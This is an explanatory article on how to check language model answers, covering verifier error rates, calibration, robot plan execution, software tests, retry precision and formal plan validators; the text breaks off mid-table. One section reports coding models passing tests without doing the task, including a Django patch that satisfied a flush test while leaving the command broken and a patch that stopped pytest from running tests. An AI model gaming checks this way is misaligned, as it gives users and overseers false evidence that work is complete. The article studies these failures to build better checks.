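# How to check whether a language model's answer is correct: running it, planning checks, repeated sampling, self-evaluation and human review

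## What counts as checking an answer and how to measure a check

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. No step compares the answer with the facts, so a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. Anyone who plans to act on the answer needs a separate way to accept or reject it. Researchers call this a verifier, or a check. It takes a question and a proposed answer and returns a verdict or a score. Checks range from comparing a number with an answer key to asking an expert. Most checks are sometimes wrong, so choosing one requires finding out how often.

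### Why one question gets several answers

A model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. Most of this variation is deliberate. The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. A different token early on can change everything after it. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* that slightly rewording a question about counting full stops can also change the answer.

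Answers often vary even when the temperature is set to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server was. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the processors has a similar effect. The effect is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in the first few tokens can change the rest of the chain of thought.

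A candidate is one such answer before anybody has accepted or rejected it. Variation among candidates makes results harder to reproduce, but it can also help someone find a right answer, because a second candidate may be right when the first is wrong. This requires some way to tell right candidates from wrong ones.

### Checking compared with producing

Checking is worthwhile mainly when it is easier than producing the answer. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Wei also points out that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a candidate by comparing the two. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for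 Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes this argument formally. It also shows that checking can be harder than producing when many answers are right, because a producer needs only one of them while a checker must decide the borderline cases.

The evidence on whether language models check answers better than they produce them is mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. Each model's judgments were correct more often than its steps were. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would already match its share of correct steps. For factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no advantage for checking. Its own experiments with invented facts found an advantage only at certain levels of exposure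 to the facts in training.

Preparation can make an answer easier to check. Wei notes that a competition problem is trivial to check with the answer key, and that a program is easy to check once someone has written tests that cover enough cases.

The evidence for a check usually comes from one of five sources. Someone can run the answer and observe what happens in the environment. Software can test a plan or a proof against formal rules in a written specification. Other samples from the same model can be compared with the candidate answer to see whether they agree. The model can judge the answer itself, using one more prompt that asks how likely the answer is to be right or what is wrong with it. People can also read the answer and judge it. Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024) list most of these sources in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, a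 paper about a simulated robot. Their list includes sampling, other sources of knowledge such as a planner or a language model, and human feedback.

Finding a fault is also separate from fixing it. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, by Pan, Saxon and colleagues, divides the work among a model that answers, a critic that gives feedback and a component that repairs the answer. The measures below apply to the critic.

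### What "correct" means for the task

The meaning of "correct" varies from task to task, and it settles which checks are possible at all.

Sometimes checking an answer means matching a value. A mathematics problem with an answer key needs only a comparison, but the same answer can be written in different ways. For example, a simple text rule treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025, *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that when rule-based checkers accepted a mathematics answer, it was right at least 99% of the time. But the same checkers recognised only 86% to 93% of right answers on average, and 35% to 58% on general science questions.

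For a program, "correct" usually means that it works, but tests can show this only for the inputs they cover. Gupta and Joshi cite an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, which lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. The proof checker Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement captures the original problem.

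For robot tasks, Kirk and colleagues call an answer viable if the robot can interpret it, find the objects it mentions and carry out the actions with the body it has. The robot's software can test all of that in advance. Users differ on whether the cereal belongs in the cupboard or the pantry, so a simulation can't determine the right place, and only the user's word counts as ground truth.

Checking a factual claim requires a source that contains the fact or a person who knows it, because there is no test suite to run. Without either, one has to rely on indirect signs, such as agreement among sampled answers or the model's stated confidence.

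Anyone designing a check also has to decide whether the reasoning counts. V and colleagues distinguish outcome checks, which look only at the final answer, from process checks, which go through the steps. If the user needs a valid derivation, a right number reached through a faulty step is a wrong answer, but comparing the number with an answer key won't catch the error.

### How often a check is wrong

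Testers measure a check by comparing its verdicts with the ground truth, the verdicts they treat as correct. The **false acceptance rate** is the share of wrong candidates that the check accepts. The **false rejection rate** is the share of right candidates that it rejects. Many papers report the complements of these rates instead. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of right candidates that the check accepts, and specificity, or the true negative rate, is the share of wrong candidates that it rejects. **Precision** is the share of accepted candidates that are right. Users tend to care most about precision because they see only the accepted candidates.

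A check's precision depends on the share of answers that are right as well as on its two error rates. Suppose a check accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and we run it on two batches of 1,000 answers.

| | 800 of 1,000 right | 200 of 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 760 | 190 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 240 |
| All answers accepted | 820 | 430 |
| Precision | 92.7% | 44.2% |

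The check is the same in both columns, yet in the second batch more than half of what it accepts is wrong. Write π for the share of candidates that are right (the base rate), t for the share of right candidates that the check accepts, and f for its false acceptance rate. Then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

When a check accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by t/f, which is about 3.2 here. Odds of 4 to 1 become nearly 13 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 become about 0.8 to 1.

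On the harder batch, eliminating every false rejection would raise precision only to 45.5%, while cutting the false acceptance rate from 30% to 5% would raise it to 82.6%. This is why false acceptances matter so much in a system that keeps generating until an answer passes. As *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) notes, rejecting right answers reduces such a system's throughput but not its precision.

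Nor do more attempts get round a leaky check. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the chance of submitting a right answer when a system makes N independent attempts at a question and picks at random among those the check accepts:

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that the check accepts an attempt, right or wrong. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, the check above gives a = 0.19 and s = 0.43. The success rate is 19% with one attempt and 41.5% with five. More attempts can't raise it above 44.2%, the precision from the table.

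However, a check can achieve a low false acceptance rate by rejecting nearly everything. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 recent models wrote executable checks for the work of AI agents. The checks rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, the checks written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the invalid solutions designed to pass them, but only 23% of the valid ones. Any report should therefore include the acceptance rates for both valid and invalid answers. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends summarizing them with Youden's J, which is t − f and does not depend on the base rate. J is 0.65 for the check in the table and zero for a check that accepts everything or rejects everything.

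### Ranking answers and deciding about them

Many checks return a number instead of a verdict. The number can be good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, or it can be accurate as a probability, so that about 70% of the answers given 0.7 are right.

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher score. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

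**Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match the share of answers that are right. If a score is calibrated, 80% of the answers it puts at 80% are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes two common measures. The **expected calibration error** is calculated by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by bin size. The **Brier score** is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

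Three made-up scoring rules, applied to 100 answers of which 70 are right, show how far these measures can diverge.

| Scoring rule | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every answer | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 for right answers, 0.5 for wrong ones | 1 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

The second rule is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The third separates them perfectly, although its scores are poor estimates of the probability that an answer is correct. Its calibration error also depends on the bins. Putting 0.5 and 0.6 into one wide bin lowers the error from 0.43 to 0.13. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about this sensitivity and add that papers rarely justify their choice of bins.

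With only a labelled sample, we can correct the third rule's scores by mapping 0.6 to 1 and 0.5 to 0. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives the general result that a strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged but can change the Brier score. No rescaling would make the first two rules able to rank answers.

Accepting or rejecting an answer also requires a cutoff. Measures of decisions all depend on it, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out, whereas AUROC summarizes performance across every possible cutoff and doesn't show which one to use. Suppose the right candidate scores 0.9 and the wrong one 0.8 on an easy question, while on a hard question they score 0.5 and 0.4. Picking the higher score gives the right answer both times, but a single cutoff of 0.7 accepts the wrong answer to the easy question and rejects the right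 answer to the hard one.

The mismatch can also make a check look better than it is. For scores of candidate fixes on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 with all the problems pooled but 0.75 within a problem. Scores ran higher on problems that were easier to solve, which raises the pooled figure but doesn't help in choosing between two fixes for the same bug. Ranking within questions is the relevant measure for choosing among candidates, while deciding whether to act on an answer requires the error rates and precision at the chosen cutoff.

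### Measuring a check on a labelled sample

The base-rate example kept the error rates fixed while the share of right answers changed, but in practice the error rates change too. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model tends to reason consistently from an early mistake. With a false acceptance rate of 83%, a check adds very little. If it still accepted 95% of right answers, its precision on the batch with 800 right would be 82.1%, compared with 80% with no check.

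Difficulty affects the other error. Gupta and Joshi, drawing on the same experiments, report false rejections of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Error rates from somebody else's benchmark are therefore a rough guide at best. A check needs measuring on answers like those it will face, and a small labelled set is usually enough to start:

1. Write down what counts as correct, including which equivalent forms to allow.
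2. Draw questions from real use, keeping the mix of easy and hard ones, and generate candidates with the same model, prompt and settings that will be in service.
3. Label each candidate right or wrong without looking at the check's verdict. (Getting reliable labels from people is a subject in itself.)
4. Run the check, count the four combinations of label and verdict, and compute the two error rates separately.
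5. If the check gives a score, choose the cutoff on one part of the sample and measure the error rates on the rest.

The sample needs enough right and wrong answers. When a model is usually right, it makes sense to collect extra wrong answers. This doesn't distort the check's error rates as long as the extra wrong answers resemble the ordinary ones. It does change the precision measured on the sample, so precision has to be calculated with the formula above, using the base rate from real use.

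Small samples also give wide confidence intervals. If a check accepts 30 of 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval for its false acceptance rate runs from roughly 21% to 39%, so its precision on the harder batch could be anywhere from 38% to 53%. If a check accepts none of 30 wrong answers, its true rate could still be nearly 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggest labelling a pilot of about 10 examples of each label, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind narrows the interval most. In one of their cases, it took about 200 labelled examples, split evenly between the labels, to estimate a model's accuracy with an interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

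The labels can also be wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16.4% of a model's "wrong" answers were correct but had been mislabeled because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

The error rates can also be used to correct the share of answers that a check passes, a misleading figure that people often report. On the harder batch, the check passes 43% of answers although only 20% are right. Lee and colleagues use a standard correction from medical testing, (pass rate − f) / (t − f), which here gives (0.43 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.20. The corrected share can then be used in the precision formula, so a new batch needs no new labels as long as the error rates stay the same.

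A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one language model grade two others on biology questions and found a Youden's J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. The correction divides by J, so a value as small as 0.09 magnifies every error in the estimate. When one model's labelled set was used to correct both models' scores, the better model came out worse, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler advises labelling some answers from each model before sharing error rates between them.

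## Running the answer and ranking by the result

Some answers can be carried out, such as a program, a command or a plan for a robot. The most direct check on these is to carry them out and see what happens. The result comes from outside the model, so a program that crashes counts as wrong however well it reads. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Generate one or more candidates.
2. Put the environment into a known starting state. It can be the real environment, a copy of it or a simulator.
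3. Run one candidate and record what happens, including errors and side effects.
4. Restore the starting state before running the next candidate.
5. Use the results. One can rank the candidates and take the best, discard those that failed, or generate another and try again, often after adding the error message to the prompt.

Someone still has to decide what counts as success in step 3, and that decision has false acceptance and false rejection rates, like any other check.

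### Three early robot systems

Three robot systems from 2022 used the results of actions in different ways. Language models could already write plausible plans for household tasks, but they had no information about the room or what the robot could do in it.

Logeswaran, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Subgoal Planning with Language Models*, ran plans in a simulated home to learn how to rank them. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, 22 worked examples and an instruction, such as moving a heated slice of apple to a table. A search over the model's most probable outputs produced ten candidate plans. The right plan was among the ten for 71% of instructions but came first for only 36%, so better ranking could help a lot. The researchers ran plans for 1,000 instructions, labelled each plan a success or a failure, and trained a small model on the results to rank plans using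 the instruction, the plan and a map of what was in the room.

On a new task, the agent took the next step of the top-ranked plan, dropped the candidates that no longer fitted the steps already done, and ranked the rest again, rather than trying out all ten plans. One instruction mentioned a "white table with shelving". The language model's first two guesses were a side table and a shelf, but the room had neither, and the ranking model moved the plan with the dining table to the top.

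Ranking raised the share of completed tasks from 19.8% to 23.9%. Supplying the correct subgoals raised it to 37.2%, so ranking achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Even with the correct subgoals, the robot failed on 63% of tasks because the software that moved it made mistakes, so judging each plan by a single run would reject most of the good ones.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, scored each step before the robot took it. Their system, SayCan, had a menu of skills with short descriptions such as "pick up the sponge". The language model gave the probability that each description was a sensible next step. A second model, which had learned by trial and error in a simulator, looked at the camera image and estimated the chance that the robot would complete the skill from where it stood. SayCan multiplied the two:

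score = P(step is useful, given the instruction) × P(robot completes the step, given its surroundings).

Suppose someone asks for an apple, and the language model gives "pick up the apple" a probability of 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.3. If no apple is in view, the robot's chances of completing these steps might be 0.1 and 0.8. Multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.06 and 0.24, so the robot looks for an apple. It then adds that step to the prompt, scores every skill again and continues until "done" has the highest score.

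Human raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, compared with 67% when the language model chose the steps alone. The difference was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room. SayCan planned seven of these correctly, while the language model alone planned two correctly.

However, SayCan had no explicit way to detect that a step had failed. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added one. After each action, a success detector checked whether the action had worked. The system added the result to the prompt as text, and could also add a list of the objects in view. The language model then chose the next step, which might be to repeat the same action.

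In tests on a real robot arm that stacked blocks and sorted objects, with random errors added to its movements, the arm succeeded 20% of the time when it looked at the objects only once, at the start. Updating the list of objects raised this to 45%, success detection alone raised it to 40%, and the two together raised it to 90%. These figures come from ten runs of each of the two tasks. Over 120 evaluations in a kitchen, SayCan succeeded 30.8% of the time. Success detection raised this to 48.7%, and adding descriptions of the objects, which people supplied, raised it to 60.4%. Much of the gain came from trials in which somebody deliberately made the robot's actions fail. In those trials, SayCan completed none of the tasks in two of the three task groups.

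Checking only the latest action can also miss a failure of the whole task. For example, a robot may place the fourth block correctly but knock over the tower while doing so. In simulated stacking, detecting whether each action succeeded raised the completion rate from 4% to 10%, while a description of overall progress raised it to 26%. When the success detector wrongly reported a failure, the robot repeated an action, but when it wrongly reported a success, the language model planned the next steps as if the action had worked.

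### Actions that cannot be undone and trials that mislead

If a check wrongly rejects a successful attempt, a system that retries will repeat the action. This does little harm only if the rejected attempt has no lasting effects. Repeating a successful grasp wastes a few seconds, but repeating a successful payment charges the buyer twice. It therefore makes sense to sort the candidates' actions, before running them, by whether the starting state can be restored. A program can run in a disposable copy of the system, and a database can roll back an uncommitted change, but a sent email or a spilled drink can't be undone.

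If the environment can't be restored after an action, the check has to come before the action. That check can be SayCan's estimate of success, a trial on a copy, a check against formal rules or approval by a person. Effects left over from one candidate can also distort the comparison with the next. One way to detect this is to run the same candidate at the beginning and end of the batch. If the results differ, the reset may be incomplete or the environment may vary by itself.

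A trial on a copy is less reliable when the copy differs from the real setting. Ahn and colleagues measured the difference by giving SayCan the same instructions in a mock kitchen, a physical replica where the robot's skills had been trained, and in a real office kitchen.

| | Mock kitchen | Real kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 84% | 81% |
| Successful execution | 74% | 60% |

Results from the mock kitchen were therefore a good guide to planning but overstated how well the robot would carry out its plans. The gap was widest for explicit instructions such as "Move the rice chips to the far counter". The robot planned 93% of these correctly in both kitchens, but it carried out 87% successfully in the mock kitchen and only 47% in the real one. There were only 15 such instructions, so the number of successes fell from 13 to seven.

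To find where a simulator and the real environment disagree, evaluators have to run a sample of candidate answers in both and compare the verdicts, because the simulator's results alone can't show the gap. Treating the real result as ground truth gives the simulator's false acceptance and false rejection rates. A simulator that reliably detects only some kinds of failure can still filter out candidates that fail in those ways.

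### Software tests

Software is easy to copy, reset and rerun, and running tests on code is now the most common form of this check. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it was before the developers fixed the problem, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code.

The model writes the patch without access to the tests, and the patch must pass every test in two groups to be accepted. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code, so passing them is evidence that the patch fixes the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code, so continuing to pass them is evidence that the patch breaks nothing else. Both groups are needed because a patch that changes nothing would pass the second, and one that handles only the reported example and damages the rest of the program might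 pass the first.

The tests usually come from the developers' fix. People who build collections of these tests typically confirm that the official fix passes and the old code fails. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shows a fix can pass the tests. It doesn't show that every correct fix will pass or that every incorrect one will fail.

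In everyday use, a new bug may not have tests, so a model has to write them. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) measured how well such tests pick the best of 16 patches for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-Coder wrote the patches, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the code and wrote the tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
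|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% |
| By running model-written tests | 49.0% |
| By a model reading the patch | 50.2% |
| By a model grading the patch against a checklist | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 65.6% |

The generated tests recovered about a third of the gain available from a perfect choice of patch. They did slightly worse than a model that read the patches without running them, and the gap was larger against a checklist written after exploring the code. A generated test has to run in the project's setup and separate good patches from bad ones. If all 16 patches pass or all 16 fail, the test doesn't help choose between them. The results also depend on SWE-bench Verified's own tests, which served as ground truth and have faults.

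### Tests that reject correct answers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the problems, accepting only a particular implementation, and too wide in 18.8%, checking for features that were not in the description. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

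One narrow test concerned pylint, a tool that inspects Python code. The report was a request for pylint's diagrams to show the type information that programmers write in their code. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by name. That name wasn't in the report, so a patch that solved the problem without a function of that name failed before the tests could check anything.

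OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that a model often failed, so the 59.4% flaw rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and didn't examine the other 362. Zhang and colleagues cite a later audit that found about 30% of tasks broken in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended as a replacement.

When a model repeatedly fails a task, that is a useful sign that the task's tests reject reasonable fixes. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding models. To confirm each suspected fault, they had a model write an alternative fix that followed the issue report but differed from the official fix in the suspicious detail, then ran the tests on it. On this evidence, tests rejected reasonable fixes in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks. In a sample balanced by difficulty, 74%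 of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts had this fault, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

Sometimes the fix is just to state in the task description what the test requires. Doing so raised the model's average number of passes by 2.1 out of eight, and in one case a single added sentence raised passes from zero to seven. For tests that evaluators write themselves, removing the unnecessary requirement is often better.

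A model can also pass a narrow test because it already knows the official answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. To pass one of them, a solution needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not require. The model's reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced this parameter. Passing such a task is partly evidence that the model's training data included the fix.

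### Wrong answers that pass

The opposite error matters more to someone who plans to use the answer. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how well tests identify correct patches. The first four rows below come from that review, and the last comes from Zhang and colleagues. Every patch counted had passed the tests originally used to judge it.

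| Passing patches | Further check | Failed the further check |
|---|---|---|
| 877 from three systems on SWE-bench Verified | All the developers' available tests | 68 (7.8%) |
| 11,041 on SWE-bench Verified | A strengthened set of tests | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed model-written tests | Withheld tests | 50 (21.8%) |
| 176 from GPT-4o that passed model-written tests | Withheld tests | 58 (33.0%) |
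| 1,854 from a small model on SWE-Gym | A search for counterexamples | 26.1% |

These percentages are shares of accepted patches, so subtracting one from 100% gives an upper estimate of precision if the further check rejects no correct patches. They are not false acceptance rates, which also depend on how many wrong patches the tests caught. They also come from different models and tasks, so their average would mean little.

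The further checks don't always show whether a patch is correct, either. Researchers also generated inputs to compare each of the 877 patches with the developers' fix, and 260 behaved differently. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and four right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the bug reports didn't make clear what the program should do.

For the last row, Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as a false pass only if two models classified it as wrong and a script produced the same output from the old code and the official fix but a different output from the patch. The 26.1% could be too low, because this rule detects damage to existing behaviour but misses incomplete repairs, and another 37.3% of the patches remained undetermined. It could also be too high, because when two of the researchers examined 15 of the supposed false passes without seeing the verdicts,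 one judged 10 wrong and the other 12.

Security faults are especially easy to miss because ordinary tests use harmless inputs. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven coding systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security tasks. Of 1,030 usable results, 252 passed the functional checks but triggered a security warning, and manual review confirmed that 170 of these were insecure. One task involved a program that built a system command from a user's text, which lets an attacker add commands. The patch limited the text's length and renamed some variables but still ran the command, and it passed because the tests used harmless text.

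The researchers chose tasks to find different kinds of fault, so 170 out of 1,030 isn't an estimate of how often models write insecure code. The 1,030 also include results that failed the functional checks. The study does show that security needs its own tests, with hostile inputs. In 52 of the 170 cases, the patch introduced a new weakness, so testing only for the original one would not be enough.

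### Retrying until something passes

A system that retries can turn a low false acceptance rate into a large share of wrong answers. Suppose that a right candidate always passes, a wrong one passes 5% of the time, and each try at a question is right with probability p. A failed try leaves the chances for the next one unchanged, so an answer accepted on the fiftieth try is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. The earlier precision formula therefore applies however many tries the system makes:

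precision = p / (p + 0.05(1 − p)).

Suppose a test passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of tries are right, precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.04), or 83.3%. If 1% are right, it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or 16.8%. More tries only raise the chance that something passes. On the harder question, that chance rises from 6% with one try to 95% with 50, but five out of six accepted answers are wrong in either case, so most of the extra answers the user gets from retrying are wrong.

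A batch that mixes easy and hard questions behaves differently. If half the questions are of each kind, precision falls as the limit on tries rises:

| Tries allowed | Questions with an accepted answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 70.1% |
| 10 | 69.7% | 61.5% |
| 50 | 97.7% | 50.9% |

Easy questions tend to get a passing answer early, so later tries are mostly on hard ones. An answer that first passes on the eleventh try is right only about 38% of the time. The number of failed attempts is therefore worth recording with the accepted answer.

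In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in real programs. They used HumanEval's original tests to accept or reject programs, and a much larger set of tests as ground truth. The share of accepted programs that were wrong grew as they allowed more tries.

They then gave each correct program a value of 1, each wrong one a penalty, and no answer a value of 0. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even with no penalty for extra tries. If precision is q and the penalty for a wrong answer is c, an accepted answer is worth q − c(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above c/(1 + c). For a penalty of 4, the threshold is 80%. Precision on the easier question above exceeds that threshold, but because it never does on the harder question, the best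 number of tries there is zero.

The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, so more tries with the Code Llama models were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. The experiment assumed that the tests never rejected a correct program.

Stroebl and colleagues also concluded that a cheap, weak model can't match a strong model's single-try accuracy, however many tries it gets, if the share of its test-passing answers that are correct is below that accuracy. Several models in their experiments fell short of GPT-4o in this way. These models are now old, but the comparison applies to any pair of models.

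Average success rates can also make retrying look better than it is. In data Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a mathematics problem on 27% of tries on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A limit on tries should therefore be based on success rates for individual questions in a labelled sample.

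Better tests raise precision. On the harder question, cutting the false acceptance rate from 5% to 1% raises it from 16.8% to 50.3%. If the tests give a score, such as the number passed, one can also generate a fixed number of candidates and take the highest-scoring one. Iyengar shows that the limit on success then depends on precision among the top-scoring candidates. That can be higher or lower than precision among all accepted candidates, so it needs to be measured.

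### Passing the test without doing the task

A system that keeps whatever passes will sometimes keep an answer that passes the test in an unintended way, even if the model did not plan to cheat. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces one case in Django, software for building websites. Programs often hold output in memory for a while, and "flushing" sends it on at once. The task was to fix a situation in which Django's flush command did nothing. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point.

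A model's patch added a flush to every write but left the flush command broken. The test still passed because its two writes triggered flushes. Gao exposed the fault by clearing the record after the first write, calling flush and checking what that call alone had done. To catch this kind of fault, a test should isolate the operation the user asked for and confirm that it caused the result. The patch also crashed on output channels that accepted text but had no flush function, which had worked before the patch.

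Tests are easier to satisfy in unintended ways when the model can see them. A sign of this is a pass rate that rises faster on visible tests than on withheld ones. In an experiment reported by Wu and colleagues, the systems in the third and fourth rows of the earlier table revised their patches after seeing the results of the model-written tests. Claude's accepted patches rose from 229 to 251, and those that failed the withheld tests rose from 50 to 64. Claude therefore gained eight accepted patches that passed the withheld tests and 14 that failed them. GPT-4o gained nine and 13.

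If the model receives a failure message from a hidden test and revises its answer, the test is no longer hidden and has become part of the search for an answer. It can still catch old bugs, but judging the final answer requires tests whose contents and results played no part in choosing it.

Sometimes a candidate can affect the software that tests it. Wu and colleagues describe an early experiment on repairing PHP, a programming language, in which the altered PHP software helped run and evaluate its own tests. Gao found another case in pytest, a program that runs tests. A patch accidentally deleted a line that pytest needed to start, so none of the selected tests ran. When Gao restored the line, the tests ran and showed that the original bug was still there.

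"Did not run" should be a separate result from "passed" and "failed". A safer setup starts each candidate in a fresh environment, with clean test files and a test runner that the candidate can't change, and records each test's result by name. The software that reads those results also needs checking. In one audit that Wu and colleagues cite, correcting it changed the recorded results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

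Counterexamples can strengthen the tests over time. Zhang and colleagues turned the scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. They kept a new test only if it accepted the official fix and every patch they had not classified as a false pass. The new tests caught about a quarter of the false passes.

However, adding tests can only reduce the number of accepted answers, and some of the newly rejected answers may be right. Before the strengthened tests in the earlier table went into use, their developers found that new tests for 53 of the 500 problems depended on details of the official fix, and revised or removed those tests. Both error rates should therefore be measured again after each addition. Everyday work has no official fix to compare with, but one can run the old and new versions of a program on inputs that the change should not affect. Any difference that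 turns out to be a fault can become a new test.

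## Checking a plan against formal rules before acting

A trial run needs an environment that can be reset, unlike a hospital ward or a loaded delivery truck. If people can write down what each action requires and what it changes, software can check a plan against those rules without carrying it out. A validator that applies the rules correctly is sound, meaning it never accepts a plan that breaks them. This guarantee covers only the rules as written, so most of the remaining errors come from rules that are wrong or incomplete.

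### How a validator steps through a plan

Researchers usually write the rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes its two files. The domain file defines the kinds of object, the relations between them and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

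Blocksworld, a standard test domain, has some blocks, a table and a hand that holds one block at a time. Its rule for picking up a block from the table looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty) (on-table ?b) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (hand-empty))
               (not (on-table ?b)) (not (clear ?b))))
```

"Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. As *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) explains, VAL, the most common validator in this research, starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order. If an action's preconditions are true, VAL applies its effects to get the next state. If any precondition is false, VAL rejects the plan and reports the step and the missing fact. After the last action, it compares the final state with the goal.

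Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands on the table beside them, and the goal is A on B. A model proposes "pick up A, stack A on B". VAL rejects this at the first step because A is not clear. The repaired plan first moves C to the table:

| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
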